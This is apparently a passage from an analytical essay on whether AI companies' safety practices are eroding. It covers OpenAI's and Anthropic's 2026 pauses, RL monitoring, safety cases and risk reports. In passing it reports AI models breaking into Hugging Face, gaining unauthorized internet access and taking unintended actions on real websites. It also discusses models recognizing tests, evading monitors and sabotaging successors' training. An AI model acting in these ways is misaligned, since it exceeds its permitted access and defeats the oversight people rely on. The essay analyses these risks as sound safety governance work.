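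Interruptions are an imperfect measure of safety, because users often stop an agent for being slow or misunderstanding the task. A hidden instruction may also produce an action that looks routine, so users may not stop it. A company could test directly whether users notice attacks by planting harmless fake ones in volunteers' work and comparing how many attacks new users and experienced users catch. It would have to follow the same users over time to tell whether they had grown used to risk or whether the two groups differed from the start.

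### Pauses and tighter rules in 2026

OpenAI's voluntary pause of expensive work is evidence against steady drift at AI companies. In August, it paused work on Astra and about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest training run on hold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company also began requiring monitoring during all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which adds about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face this way because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

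OpenAI began a second pause on September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and lasted until October 1, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

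These pauses are evidence against steady drift, but most of them followed an incident, so they can't show that the companies had not been drifting before, just as NASA's halt to flights after Challenger can't show that about NASA. Stopping because a model might have reached a threshold is better evidence, since the company didn't wait for that model to cause harm. But OpenAI issued its warning about Astra less than three weeks after discovering its agents' role in the break-in, and might have been less cautious if there had been no recent incident.

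A company's requirements for restarting are more informative than the length of its pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Barkett and colleagues make a similar recommendation for releases, that each stage should require positive evidence of safety and that the people who can stop a release should be independent of those who want to ship it. OpenAI calls a full safety case "an aspirational north star", so current practice does not yet meet this standard.

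Accounts also conflict about who does this work. The 2023 framework made OpenAI's preparedness team responsible for testing models and maintaining the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI weakened part of its oversight in the same summer that it tightened its monitoring.

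Anthropic went further on November 30, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps toward rules that should apply to everyone. Amodei also proposes speed limits on AI that improves itself, and says that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees'.

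Amodei argues that careful companies can start a "race to the top", because recruits and customers reward them and rivals then copy their practices. If he is right, competition can tighten safety rules as well as loosen them, and Barkett and colleagues' test would be wrong to count every response to a rival as normalization. Anthropic's pause could show which effect is stronger. If rivals release comparable models in the meantime, Anthropic will be under pressure to resume before its safeguards are ready.

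Pausing a model's general release also leaves some risks in place, because the developer can still use the model internally. Anthropic's policy says that, in the near term, dangerous sabotage by a misaligned model is most likely to occur inside AI companies, where models can influence how their successors are trained and tested.

Anthropic has also met one of its safety goals early. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. The company's goal was that by January 2027 the system would find at least as much as hundreds of outside participants could together, and it says it succeeded in October 2026. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, but a company whose standards were simply eroding would be more likely to postpone such goals than to meet them early.

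### Safety that depends on weakness

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR agreed in an October review of that part of the report, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Under Anthropic's policy, the argument for safety may similarly "rely heavily on capability limitations" at first, when the danger is only just plausible.

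Such an argument can be perfectly sound on the day someone makes it. Roughly, the chance that a model causes a catastrophe of this kind is

P(it is able) × P(it tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries).

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is able to carry out a harmful action, a 10% chance that it would try, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is 0.1%. If a later model has an 80% chance of being able, the risk rises to 4%, even though the model is no more likely to try and the safeguards are no more likely to fail.

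Safety tests and monitoring may well become less reliable, since a more capable model could be better at recognizing tests and avoiding monitors. Meanwhile, the developer will have built up a longer record of models that did no harm. If those models were incapable of causing a catastrophe, the record is little evidence of what a capable one would do, just as the shuttle's 24 safe flights were little evidence of how a launch in the cold would go.

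In the report, Anthropic argues that experience with its earlier models suggests that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. This is reasonable as one piece of evidence, and Anthropic also relies on experiments with deliberately harmful training and on tests of the current models. It lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment. But the argument could still lead to this mistake if a later report gave it more weight simply because more models had been released without a disaster. Barkett and colleagues therefore want each new generation of models to have evidence of safety that doesn't depend on how earlier generations behaved.

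A developer that bases an assurance on a model's limited capability should state what would end that assurance, such as a test result showing that the limit no longer holds. An expiry date is less reliable because nobody knows how fast the next model will improve. Anthropic intends its risk reports to stay applicable for several months. The August report covered its models as of July 15, and by November 10, less than four months later, Anthropic had declared that its threshold for automated research was met.
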